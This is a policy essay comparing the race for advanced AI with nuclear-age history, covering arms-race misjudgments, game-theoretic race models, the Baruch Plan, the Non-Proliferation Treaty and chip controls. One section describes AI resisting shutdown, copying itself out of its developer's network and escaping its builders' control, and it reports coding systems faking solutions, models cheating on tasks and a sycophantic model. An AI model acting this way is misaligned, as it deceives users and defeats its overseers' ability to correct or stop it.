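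The fourth element is the most important. Mazarr credits guaranteed retaliation with keeping the nuclear peace, and he wants this element to play a similar role, so that no attacker could expect to escape the consequences. He concedes that promises alone would not overcome the distrust between Washington and Beijing. The third element may also undermine the first, because a rival may find it hard to tell an effort to keep up from an effort to win.

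Resilient Equilibrium rests on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, be much better in some fields than in others, and take years to produce usable weapons and goods. If he is right, no single moment will give one country control of the rest. The more pressing dangers will be separate harms that accumulate, such as an engineered pathogen or an attack on a power grid, and sabotaging a rival's data centres would not prevent most of them. Long delays between AI discoveries and their military use would support the forecast, as would continued small gaps between American and Chinese systems. Mazarr accepts that a single decisive threshold could change everything, and a sudden, broad leap by one country's secret systems would be strong evidence against his forecast.

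Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on AI making a leap in capability through recursive self-improvement, but a slow one. It fits a world in which the recursion takes many months, outsiders can see it, and sabotage sets it back by years without starting a war. Nobody could respond in time to a much faster recursion, and sabotage would be unnecessary if AI advanced steadily everywhere.

The choice also depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be to the country that built it. MAIM would slow AI development if it worked, but neither Rideout nor Resilient Equilibrium is meant to. Delaney points out that someone who thinks developers cannot make superintelligence safe without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one. Anyone who thinks such a pause is probably unnecessary, or that nuclear war is the greater danger, has little reason to take that risk.

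## Racing under shared risk

A government that fears a rival's AI can try to sabotage it, prepare to withstand it, or build its own first. The United States tried to build first twice in the nuclear age, against Germany in the 1940s and against the Soviet Union in the late 1950s. Both times it badly misjudged how much effort its rival was making. In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield, then a researcher on catastrophic risk at Cambridge, retold both stories as a warning to people working on AI.

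### The German bomb

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. By 1939 German chemists had split the uranium atom, and Szilard feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. That August he and Albert Einstein wrote to warn President Roosevelt. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. The Manhattan Project that followed cost about 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its most expensive year.

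Germany gave up trying to build an atomic bomb in June 1942. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), Albert Speer, who ran German arms production, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. The arms industry also needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The Americans did not produce a chain reaction until that December. They therefore spent most of the money for their bomb after their only serious competitor had dropped out.

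In November 1944, Allied investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. At about that time, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, heard that there was no German bomb to deter, and left. Belfield, following the memoir of the nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, writes that no other scientist resigned for this reason. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States dropped its bombs on Japan three months later.

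Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to press for the project, given what they knew. Letting Hitler have the only atomic bombs would have been far worse than wasting some money. Their decision to continue after 1944 is harder to defend on their original grounds. By then the project had another enemy, and thousands of people's work depended on it.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, before the United States had tested one successfully, and launched Sputnik that October. In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and American analysts accepted this as fact. If he was right, Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground, as Wohlstetter had feared. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written for the CIA,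 compares the forecasts of early 1960 with what the Soviet Union actually built.

| | Actual number of Soviet ICBM launchers | US Air Force's forecast | Other intelligence agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| Middle of 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| Middle of 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The analysts had one good clue in August 1959, when a panel of experts noticed that the Soviet Union had carried out only 15 missile tests since the previous November, rather than the 20 to 30 they had expected. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was not running a crash programme. But nobody had identified any launch site, and the agencies assumed that a missile still in testing would soon be in service. In fact, Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a better model.

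Belfield, again following Ellsberg, dates the discovery that the Soviet Union had only four missiles to June 1961. Government records suggest that the agencies corrected themselves more gradually. Their June estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers, which a September memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian called "probably too high." Later that month they cut their estimate to 10 to 25, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), though the Air Force still estimated about 50. The United States had about 40 ICBMs by then, and it did not slow down when it learned how few the Soviet Union had.

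The September estimate also put the number of Soviet medium-range missile launchers at 250 to 300, most of them within range of Western Europe. The Soviet Union had been building missiles quickly, but mostly ones that could not reach the United States.

### What the cases prove about China

Readers of Belfield's essay objected that he had picked two cases in which Americans overestimated a rival. Americans have also underestimated rivals, as they did with the first Soviet atomic bomb. Belfield replied that he meant to tell a cautionary tale, not to show which mistake is more common. His cases show that very able people with access to secrets can be wrong about a race, and that a project may continue after the reason for it has gone, but they cannot show that Americans are wrong about China.

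China is plainly competing in AI, whereas Germany had no serious bomb project after 1942. Chinese companies release models that anyone can test, and these are only months behind the best American ones. The Bulletin's article reassured readers in 2022 that the United States and its allies dominated advanced chips and the most influential AI research, but that isn't much comfort now that Chinese models are so close.

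It is less clear that China is racing to build AGI. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites evidence that the United States may care more about building the most advanced models and China more about spreading them through its economy. If so, Americans could repeat the mistake of the missile gap by misreading the purpose of a real effort. But China's leaders could change their minds, and a secret AGI programme would be much harder to find than a launch site.

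A government could also bluff, as Khrushchev did. The engineer Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that a state can fake advances in AI fairly easily and so provoke others into expensive efforts to match something that may be impossible. The danger applies especially to secret military systems, since outsiders can test a published model themselves.

Scholars usually define an arms race by unusually fast growth in military spending or forces. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) describes one definition under which defence budgets grow by more than 10 per cent a year, compared with a historical average of 4 or 5 per cent. Competition in AI hardly fits, because companies supply most of the money. That is a good reason not to call it an arms race, but it is still a cause for concern, since companies can neglect safety to beat each other even if governments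 buy no weapons.

### When the winner can lose

Winning a nuclear race was fairly safe for the winner, because, apart from accidents, an atomic bomb harmed only the people its owner chose to attack. Physicists on both sides briefly worried about one exception, that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, which would have been as bad for the winner as for the loser. Belfield mentions that Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist in the German programme, could not guarantee that this would not happen. American physicists ruled it out by calculation before the first test.

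Nobody can do a similar calculation for advanced AI. Unlike a bomb, an AI system that acts on its own pursues goals, and training may give it goals its developers did not intend. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, writes that developers find it ever easier to build systems that know what people want, but harder to make them care. A system with almost any goal, even advancing mathematics, has a reason to avoid interference, because it cannot pursue the goal if someone switches it off. It might therefore copy itself outside its developer's network. Delaney considers the extreme case, in which a state beats its foreign rival to superintelligence, then loses power to the system it built.

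Developers do not fully control present systems. In 2025 Brundage reported that coding systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code, sometimes produced work that only looked like a solution, and that OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model because it flattered users. He also cited RAND's finding that the leading companies were years away from protecting their models against skilled government hackers. As of December 2026, leading models still sometimes cheat on tasks, and methods for aligning and monitoring them remain imperfect. Faking a test result is far from overthrowing a government, but the developers did not want these faults either, and some still reached the public.

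### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Mathematicians at RAND devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In it, two suspects are held in separate cells. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. Abraham and colleagues, also at RAND, asked when a race to AGI has this structure.

In the model, two countries each choose to develop AGI carefully or to accelerate and give less attention to risk. The country that finishes first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. If at least one accelerates, both lose *c*, the harm from a more dangerous AGI.

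Suppose, with invented numbers, that *A* is 100, *B* is 20, *x* is 0.25 and *c* is 10. The average payoffs, with "our" country's first in each pair, are:

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **We are careful** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **We accelerate** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

This race is a prisoner's dilemma. A country that accelerates gets 70 instead of 60 if its rival is careful, and 50 instead of 30 if its rival also accelerates. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50, although both would have gotten 60 by being careful.

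Now raise the shared cost from 10 to 30:

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **We are careful** | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| **We accelerate** | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

We no longer want to accelerate if the rival is careful, because 60 is better than 50. If it accelerates, though, we still do better to follow. Game theorists call this a coordination game, because mutual care and mutual haste are both stable and each country wants to do what the other does. In general the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if

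(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains on average by accelerating alone, which in this example is 20.

A larger shared cost also means that caution requires less trust. When *c* is 30, we should be careful only if we think the chance that the rival will accelerate is less than one-third. When *c* is 100, we should be careful if we think that chance is no more than 80 per cent. In this model, fear of catastrophe restrains the race, provided that both governments feel it. If one government still believes *c* is 10, it will accelerate whatever its rival does, and the rival will do better to accelerate too.

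Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them builds AGI. A country might then stay careful for fear that its rival would respond to a burst of speed by accelerating permanently. This threat works best while AGI seems distant and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. It weakens as AGI seems closer, because there may be no later rounds for punishment.

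*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, analyzes a sequence of games between the United States and China. In the first game, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does best to sabotage the other. Proponents of MAIM hope that the threat of sabotage will prevent a race, but in Root's game both sides carry out the sabotage. He then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of striking first, and each makes the rivalry worse. The two countries gain a reason to cooperate, at least in keeping dangerous AI from others, only when he includes the growing risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of such AI.

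Root disagrees with Abraham and colleagues about whether repetition helps, which suggests that much depends on the modeller's assumptions. Both agree that shared danger can make cooperation rational.

### The "suicide region"

David Tan, a finance scholar, reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026). Tan argues that fear of a shared catastrophe restrained nuclear powers but will not restrain a race to AGI, however terrible the catastrophe.

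He starts with a state considering a nuclear first strike. Let *V* be the value of a successful strike, *p* the chance that it destroys the enemy's weapons before they can retaliate, *D* the cost of the catastrophe if it does not, and *I* the cost of mounting the attack. On average, striking is worth

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

If the state waits, it survives and nothing changes, which Tan counts as zero. Setting the two equal gives the smallest prize that would justify a strike:

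*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*

With *I* at 1 and *D* at 100, a strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least about 12 when the chance of success is 90 per cent, or 910 when it is 10 per cent. A worse catastrophe raises the threshold. In this model, a second-strike force deters by lowering *p*, and more destructive weapons deter by raising *D*.

In the AGI race, *V* is the value of a safe AGI, *p* the chance that it is safe and *I* the cost of deploying it. Tan assumes that AGI brings its owner a decisive strategic advantage, so the loser gets nothing. The country that deploys first receives the same average payoff as the state that strikes first. But the country that waits no longer gets zero. Its rival deploys instead, and if the rival's AGI is unsafe, the catastrophe reaches everyone. Waiting is therefore worth −(1 − *p*)*D*. This term now appears on both sides of the comparison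 and cancels out, leaving

*V* = *I* / *p*

as the point at which a country prefers to go first. *D* has disappeared from the formula.

| Chance of success | Smallest prize that justifies a nuclear first strike | Smallest prize that makes a country deploy AGI first |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 102 | 2 |
| 10% | 910 | 10 |

The middle column also shows how much an AGI would have to be worth for deploying it to be better than nobody deploying one. Tan calls the range between this figure and the one on the right the "suicide region", where countries race even though they expect to end up worse off. Suppose an AGI has an even chance of being safe and is worth 100 if it is. Deploying it leaves the country 1 worse off on average, but letting the rival deploy leaves it 50 worse off. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, these losses would be 451 and 500. The country would still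 deploy, because its expected loss would still be 49 smaller than if it waited.

The algebra is correct, but the contrast with nuclear weapons comes from Tan's assumption that a nuclear rival will hold back if the other side does, while an AGI rival is certain to deploy. A nuclear power that was certain of an imminent attack could not survive by waiting either, which is why strategists worry about preemption. And if an AGI rival would also hold back, Tan's threshold for AGI would be the same as his nuclear one.

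Most real cases lie between these extremes. Let *r* be the chance that the rival deploys if we do not. The threshold becomes

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*

With an even chance of safety, it is 2 if the rival is certain to deploy, 12 if the rival is 90 per cent likely to, and 52 if the rival is 50 per cent likely to. Catastrophe therefore stops mattering only when a government is quite sure that its restraint would achieve nothing. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas he describes a race already under way. That is fair, but a government already racing still has to guess what its rival will do.

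Tan also does not count the safety gained by waiting, although his model assumes that safety research improves with time. Suppose a country holds back and its rival deploys a year later, when extra research has raised the chance of safety from 50 to 70 per cent. The expected loss from catastrophe falls from 50 to 30, even for the country that came second. That country should then go first only if the prize is worth more than 42, rather than more than 2.

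His model is more worrying when each side trusts its own AGI more than its rival's. If we think our AGI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and theirs 50 per cent, going first reduces our expected loss from catastrophe by 10. With these numbers, we should deploy even an AGI that was worth nothing to us, to keep them from deploying theirs, and the worse the potential catastrophe, the more reason we would have to go first. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Szilard reasoned in much the same way about Hitler, though he had far better grounds for thinking his rival was worse than himself.

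Tan predicts that even a serious AI accident would not slow the race, because governments would learn from it only that *D* is larger. The Cuban missile crisis suggests otherwise. Very few people died in it, but within a year Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. An accident that frightened both governments, and let each see that the other was frightened, would lower *r* as well as raise *D*.

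He proposes to change the payoffs by making developers put up money they would lose if they deployed an uncertified AGI, or by promising the loser a share of the gains. The share would have to be large, about 49.5 per cent in the example with an even chance of safety, to keep either country from wanting to deploy too early. It is hard to imagine a government believing such a promise from a rival that had just become all-powerful.

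### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman, of Oxford, challenge people who favour racing while accepting their assumptions. They suppose that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions should fear the race itself, for three reasons.

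Rivals would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might go to war to stop it. The United States could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, if it could hide a project large enough to succeed, or if its rivals thought they could win. But the argument for racing assumes that governments do understand the stakes, such a project would probably be too big to hide, and if a rival thinks it can win, the race is close and the United States might lose.

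An AI able to defeat the armed forces of a superpower could also defeat the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, since rivals could otherwise keep up. Developers would also find it hardest to keep control during such fast growth, and a race would leave them less time to prepare.

Even if the AI obeyed, the few people who controlled it would have enormous power and could dominate their fellow citizens as easily as they could dominate foreigners. A government that raced to protect democracy from a foreign dictatorship might therefore end democracy at home.

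Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. States would rather hold back together than race, and will race only if they expect others to. This is the coordination game with the greater shared harm.

The argument works well against anyone who emphasizes the military power of superintelligence and says little about its dangers. It does not apply to people who want to lead in AI for ordinary economic reasons. Some of its claims are also weaker than others. Burdette and Demelash thought a preventive war over AI unlikely, even under pressure. An army strong enough to defeat a foreign enemy could usually also overthrow its own government, but most armies do not. The danger from a powerful AI depends on how well its developers control it, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely developers are to fail.

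Someone who favours racing can also accept all three dangers and still think losing would be worse. They might prefer a small chance of keeping control to none, and an American president with too much power to a Chinese one. If China is certain to race, *The Manhattan Trap* has no strong reply, because mutual restraint is then impossible. The paper answers that governments could check whether a rival was complying with a ban, but this depends on how well inspections would work.

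### Would a faster race be safer?

Katzke and Futerman treat haste as part of the danger, but Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a faster race might be safer because it would shorten the period before AGI. She thinks this period is the most dangerous, because governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. A state that cannot tell whether a rival's new system is for attack or defence will assume the worst and arm itself, which frightens the rival. Kreps points to the early nuclear age, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

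She also expects AGI to help governments forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and so avoid provoking a war by accident. Rival states could agree on common ways of testing their forecasts without sharing one system. Kreps assumes that governments could roughly judge each other's progress from published test results and the size of their data centres. She admits that a state might gain an advantage by hiding its progress.

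Brundage replies that fast competition makes everyone careless. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. He writes that the time companies allowed for outside testing of a new model shrank in about two years from as much as several months to days or weeks. He fears a "flash war", in which automated weapons on both sides react to each other faster than anyone can stop them. The superpowers had many years to develop the ideas and habits that made the Cold War less dangerous, but AI can change the situation in weeks.

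In 2025 Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. AI has since advanced much more in line with Brundage's forecast. But this speed has not brought the clarity Kreps hoped for, because the leading companies keep their strongest models to themselves.

The missile gap supports her claim that ignorance is dangerous, but not her remedy. The Americans built missiles as fast as they could for four years and remained badly wrong about Soviet strength until they could photograph Soviet launch sites from space. Better observation ended the confusion, and it would have done so however fast they built. Revealing the truth did not calm things down at once, either. In October 1961 an American official announced that the Soviet Union was well behind. A year later Khrushchev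 was secretly putting missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for that weakness.

Brundage's case is stronger, but it doesn't imply that one country should slow down alone. In the RAND model, a country that is careful while its rival accelerates still bears the full shared risk and probably loses the race. He therefore wants common safety standards, ways for each side to check that the other is following them, and rewards for taking part.

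## International control, secrecy and the limiting of materials

Brundage's common standards would require someone to check that each side was complying, and perhaps limits on the materials needed to cheat. The United States proposed both measures for atomic energy in 1946, but the plan failed. A less ambitious treaty succeeded in 1968. People who want international control of AI borrow from both the plan and the treaty.

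### A world owner for uranium

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal began to study how the world might control atomic energy. Oppenheimer drafted most of the resulting Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* how the report's plan would have worked.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that inspection alone would not be enough. If every country could mine uranium and run its own plants, inspectors would have to prove that some of the material was secretly going into bombs. The report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own all such material and carry out every dangerous activity itself. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to establish the owner's motives.

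Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the drafters wrongly believed nobody could use in a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would gain much of a head start if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages, and would keep making bombs until the authority existed. According to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would have relied on openness rather than immediate punishment, so the scheme needed the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate.

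Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the United Nations, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." Williams (2005) calls the speech revolutionary in its aims. Baruch had made the plan much tougher. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator, which would be swift and might include atomic attack. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium.

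Washington would have learned from the survey where the Soviet ore was before giving up anything itself. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that Moscow had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. Baruch was asking Moscow to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue with the plan.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that suited Moscow just as well. Countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months and punish violators under their own laws. The Americans would have disarmed before there was a reliable way to check on other countries. In December ten of the twelve members voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to block it.

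### Why better diplomacy would not have saved it

Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the veto. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by war, whatever the voting rules. Baruch's focus on the veto was a bad mistake, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that avoiding it would have produced an agreement. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima and did not want foreign inspectors. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Many American officials were also half-hearted about an agreement, since they expected to stay ahead for years and wanted the bomb to protect Western Europe.

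Some of the obstacles would arise between any two rivals. Disarmament has to happen in steps, and any order of steps leaves one side exposed for a while. Inspections also reveal more than they are meant to. Inspectors with enough freedom of travel to rule out a secret Soviet bomb would also have discovered where the Soviet Union was weak.

An AI treaty could easily repeat the Baruch Plan's mistake of asking the weaker side to disclose first. If it began with a count of every country's AI chips, Washington would learn how many China had smuggled in or made before it had conceded anything itself. The RAND researchers who studied nuclear history warned against such one-sided plans. The weaker side would need to gain something at each step, such as a visit to an American data centre for every Chinese one it opened to visitors.

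Zaidi and Dafoe also draw a more hopeful lesson. The physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control to Roosevelt in the summer of 1944, and less than two years later a version of it was American policy. The shock of the bomb, a terrible war and the prestige of the scientists had made governments willing to consider ideas they would normally have called naive. In February 1946, newspapers reported that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets, and support for international control fell. If a crisis over AI creates a similar opportunity, it may last only months, which is a good reason to design inspections beforehand.

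### The treaty that worked

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had the smaller aim of stopping more countries from getting the bomb. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes it as the product of a tacit partnership between Washington and Moscow, whose negotiators began serious work in 1965. Countries that had already tested nuclear weapons promised to negotiate towards disarmament and not to share their weapons. The others promised not to acquire any and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology.

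In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. Even so, the treaty has worked far better than its drafters had reason to expect.

Baruch's plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs and the Soviet Union to give up building any, whereas the 1968 treaty let both keep their arsenals. The RAND researchers attribute the treaty's success to the fact that the superpowers were by then vulnerable to each other and wanted no further nuclear rivals. This explanation fits the difference in terms well but is probably incomplete. China's test in 1964 and Soviet fear of a West German bomb added urgency, and American protection made it easier for countries such as Japan to forgo nuclear weapons.

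According to Hatz, the RAND researchers think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean. Zaidi and Dafoe point to a deeper difference. Once a state has a secure second-strike force, more nuclear weapons add little, but nobody can see a level at which more AI would stop being useful. In 1968 each superpower could therefore accept the other's arsenal without worrying much about falling behind, but a government that limited its own AI would have that worry.

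An agreement between the United States and China to keep dangerous AI from everyone else looks more promising, because both are vulnerable to an engineered disease or an attack on their banks. China would still have to give up more than the Soviet Union did under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, because Chinese companies publish some of their best models for anyone to download, while neither superpower was giving away nuclear weapons in 1968. Beijing does not seem ready to end this practice, since the AI export controls it drafted in October 2026 would exempt technology already public through open-source releases, according to AsiaOne.

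Other countries would also want something in return. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) proposes that member countries regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and withhold chips from countries that stay out. Critics say such clubs divide the world into haves and have-nots, a complaint many countries already make about the nuclear treaty. Nuclear cooperation itself has broken down among the great powers in recent years, according to a Quincy Institute brief, which argues that all of them would still benefit from it.

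### Chips as the new uranium

Withholding chips would restrict AI development as controls on bomb material restrict the building of nuclear weapons. Girish Sastry and colleagues made the fullest case for this in 2024. Unlike data and algorithms, chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make the best ones. Sastry and colleagues also recognised that the comparison with uranium has limits.

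| | Bomb material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Uranium ore is common, but enriching it or making plutonium takes specialised plants | One company, TSMC of Taiwan, dominates production of the most advanced chips |
| Detectability | Radiation and chemical traces help inspectors | Chips give off no telltale radiation, though large data centres are conspicuous |
| Civilian demand | Most power stations use uranium far below bomb grade | The same chips serve companies and armies |
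| Amount needed | Physics sets a minimum that changes little | Better algorithms keep reducing it |
| Copying the product | Every bomb needs more material | Anyone holding a trained model's weights can copy them almost for nothing |

For now, chips resemble uranium in being scarce. The chipmaker TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, so a few governments can cut off the supply of chips. But chips are scarce because the know-how to make them is rare, and other countries can acquire it. China has a strong incentive to do so.

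The falling number of chips needed to train a dangerous model is a bigger problem. Suppose training one takes 20,000 chips, and a treaty forbids anyone without a licence to own more than 10,000. If better algorithms halve the number needed each year, after two years an unlicensed developer could train the model with 5,000 chips without breaking the treaty. The limit would have to keep falling until it restricted universities and ordinary businesses. Nuclear inspectors have never faced this problem, because a bomb needs nearly as much uranium as it did decades ago.

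The ability to copy AI models weakens chip controls most against small groups. A thief who steals a model still needs chips to run it, so a chip shortage limits how many copies can run at once. This would hamper a state that wanted a million automated researchers, but would do little to stop a terrorist who wanted advice from one copy. Controls on plutonium and enriched uranium obstruct both, since both need one of these materials to make a nuclear bomb.

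The record of American chip controls up to December 2026 is mixed. In May 2026, Anthropic called them "incredibly successful" and estimated that tighter ones would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power for AI as China. Yet in December 2025 President Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful though no longer leading chip, to approved Chinese customers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to the Senate on 3 December 2026 that he now believed computers containing its chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News. Chinese models have still stayed within months of the American frontier. They might have been closer without the controls, but controls that leak this much would not have stopped anyone from getting bomb material.

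Checking how people use AI chips may be more practical than denying them access. Mauricio Baker studied nuclear verification in 2023 and argued that the difficulties of verifying AI agreements could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before, if governments focused on chips and developed the methods early. Engineers have since proposed attaching a tamper-resistant processor to each chip to confirm that its owner is following agreed rules. A simpler proposal, published in AI Frontiers, is for the United States and China to give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies without waiting for futuristic technology.

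Some AI companies have begun to give outside assessors access to their work. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI made agreements with four outside assessors the next month. The companies chose these assessors, so the arrangements do not test inspection by a rival power, but they will show how much outsiders can learn without taking secrets with them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so even full access may not reveal what a system can do.

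### The arms control dead zone

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AI itself is almost impossible to bring under arms control. Inspectors need to tell military uses from civilian ones without exposing the host's other secrets. Nuclear technology allows this because it is confined to a small part of the economy, so an inspector who visits a power station learns very little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

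AI has spread through armies and businesses, which use much the same systems. A program that routes parcels might also route ammunition. To check, an inspector might have to examine the code, the training data and the way the armed forces use it, which would reveal commercial secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control. A similar problem made Stalin's Soviet Union impossible to inspect, but with AI the technology causes the problem as much as the regime does.

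AI could also put other weapons in the dead zone. Warships have crew quarters and are recognizable as warships, but a self-steering cargo ship could carry missiles and look like any other cargo ship.

Governments can make weapons easier to recognise if they choose. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s their armed forces had moved the missiles to remote underground silos to protect them from attack, while the space agencies kept launching from above ground. The two decisions had separate reasons, but together they made the two kinds of rocket easy to tell apart.

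Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose a cartel of the leading AI states and companies, whose members would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Military systems might carry a cryptographic mark, run on special chips or separate networks, or keep records of their decisions that people can check. Members would audit one another and supply military AI only to countries that adopted the same rules. Companies might join to keep government customers and to avoid being left out. American chemical companies accepted the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because they could have lost $600 million a year outside it.

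But a mark identifies only the systems that carry it, so a government could label most of its military AI and hide the rest among civilian systems. To prevent this, inspectors would have to look at civilian systems too, which returns them to the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel could work only if any advantage from cheating was both small and brief, and if the first country with AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals. They also assumed that breakthroughs would stay fairly public because companies want customers. That assumption is less convincing now than it was in 2025, because the leading companies hold back their strongest models. The cartel would also make weapons easier to recognise without limiting how capable AI became, so it would do little about a race to superintelligence.

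But their pessimism about AI itself may go too far, because a treaty need not require full disclosure. Counting chips and measuring a data centre's electricity use would reveal much less than reading its code. In RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich points out that nuclear technology also lacked a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disputes about where that line was. Governments adopted the safeguards they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available.

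### Keeping weapons from small groups

In their AI Frontiers essay against the non-proliferation model, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue for abandoning the nuclear precedent altogether. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. They argue that even the crudest atomic bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality, so a country that cannot have the best model can do most of what it wants with a slightly worse one that is free. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely used technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

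This is a strong argument against trying to keep AI from other states, but a weaker one against trying to keep the most dangerous abilities from small groups, which need to succeed only once. Fearon considers small groups the greater danger because AGI could help them make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Even governments that disagree on most other issues have a common interest in preventing that.

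Horowitz and Kahn answer that nobody yet knows whether the risk is real. They also argue that having more physicists makes such weapons easier to build, yet governments do not regulate physics degrees as they regulate weapons. But a degree takes years to earn, usually among teachers and colleagues who might notice something wrong, whereas thousands of strangers can get advice from a model at once, in private.

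The danger from hacking is already real. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found software flaws before the company restricted it in April 2026. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls. Anthropic let more than 50 large organisations use the model to repair their software, and estimated that others would match it within six to 18 months.

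Such a short delay helps a good deal against software flaws, which people can repair once they know about them, but it would be nearly useless in nuclear policy, since nobody can make a city bombproof in a year. Horowitz and Kahn say that export controls gain time and that the important question is how to use it. The same reasoning applies to disease, but less well, because vaccines and better screening of DNA orders take longer than a software update. Non-proliferation in AI would therefore mean slowing the spread of each new ability until defences were ready, whereas the nuclear treaty aims to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons permanently.

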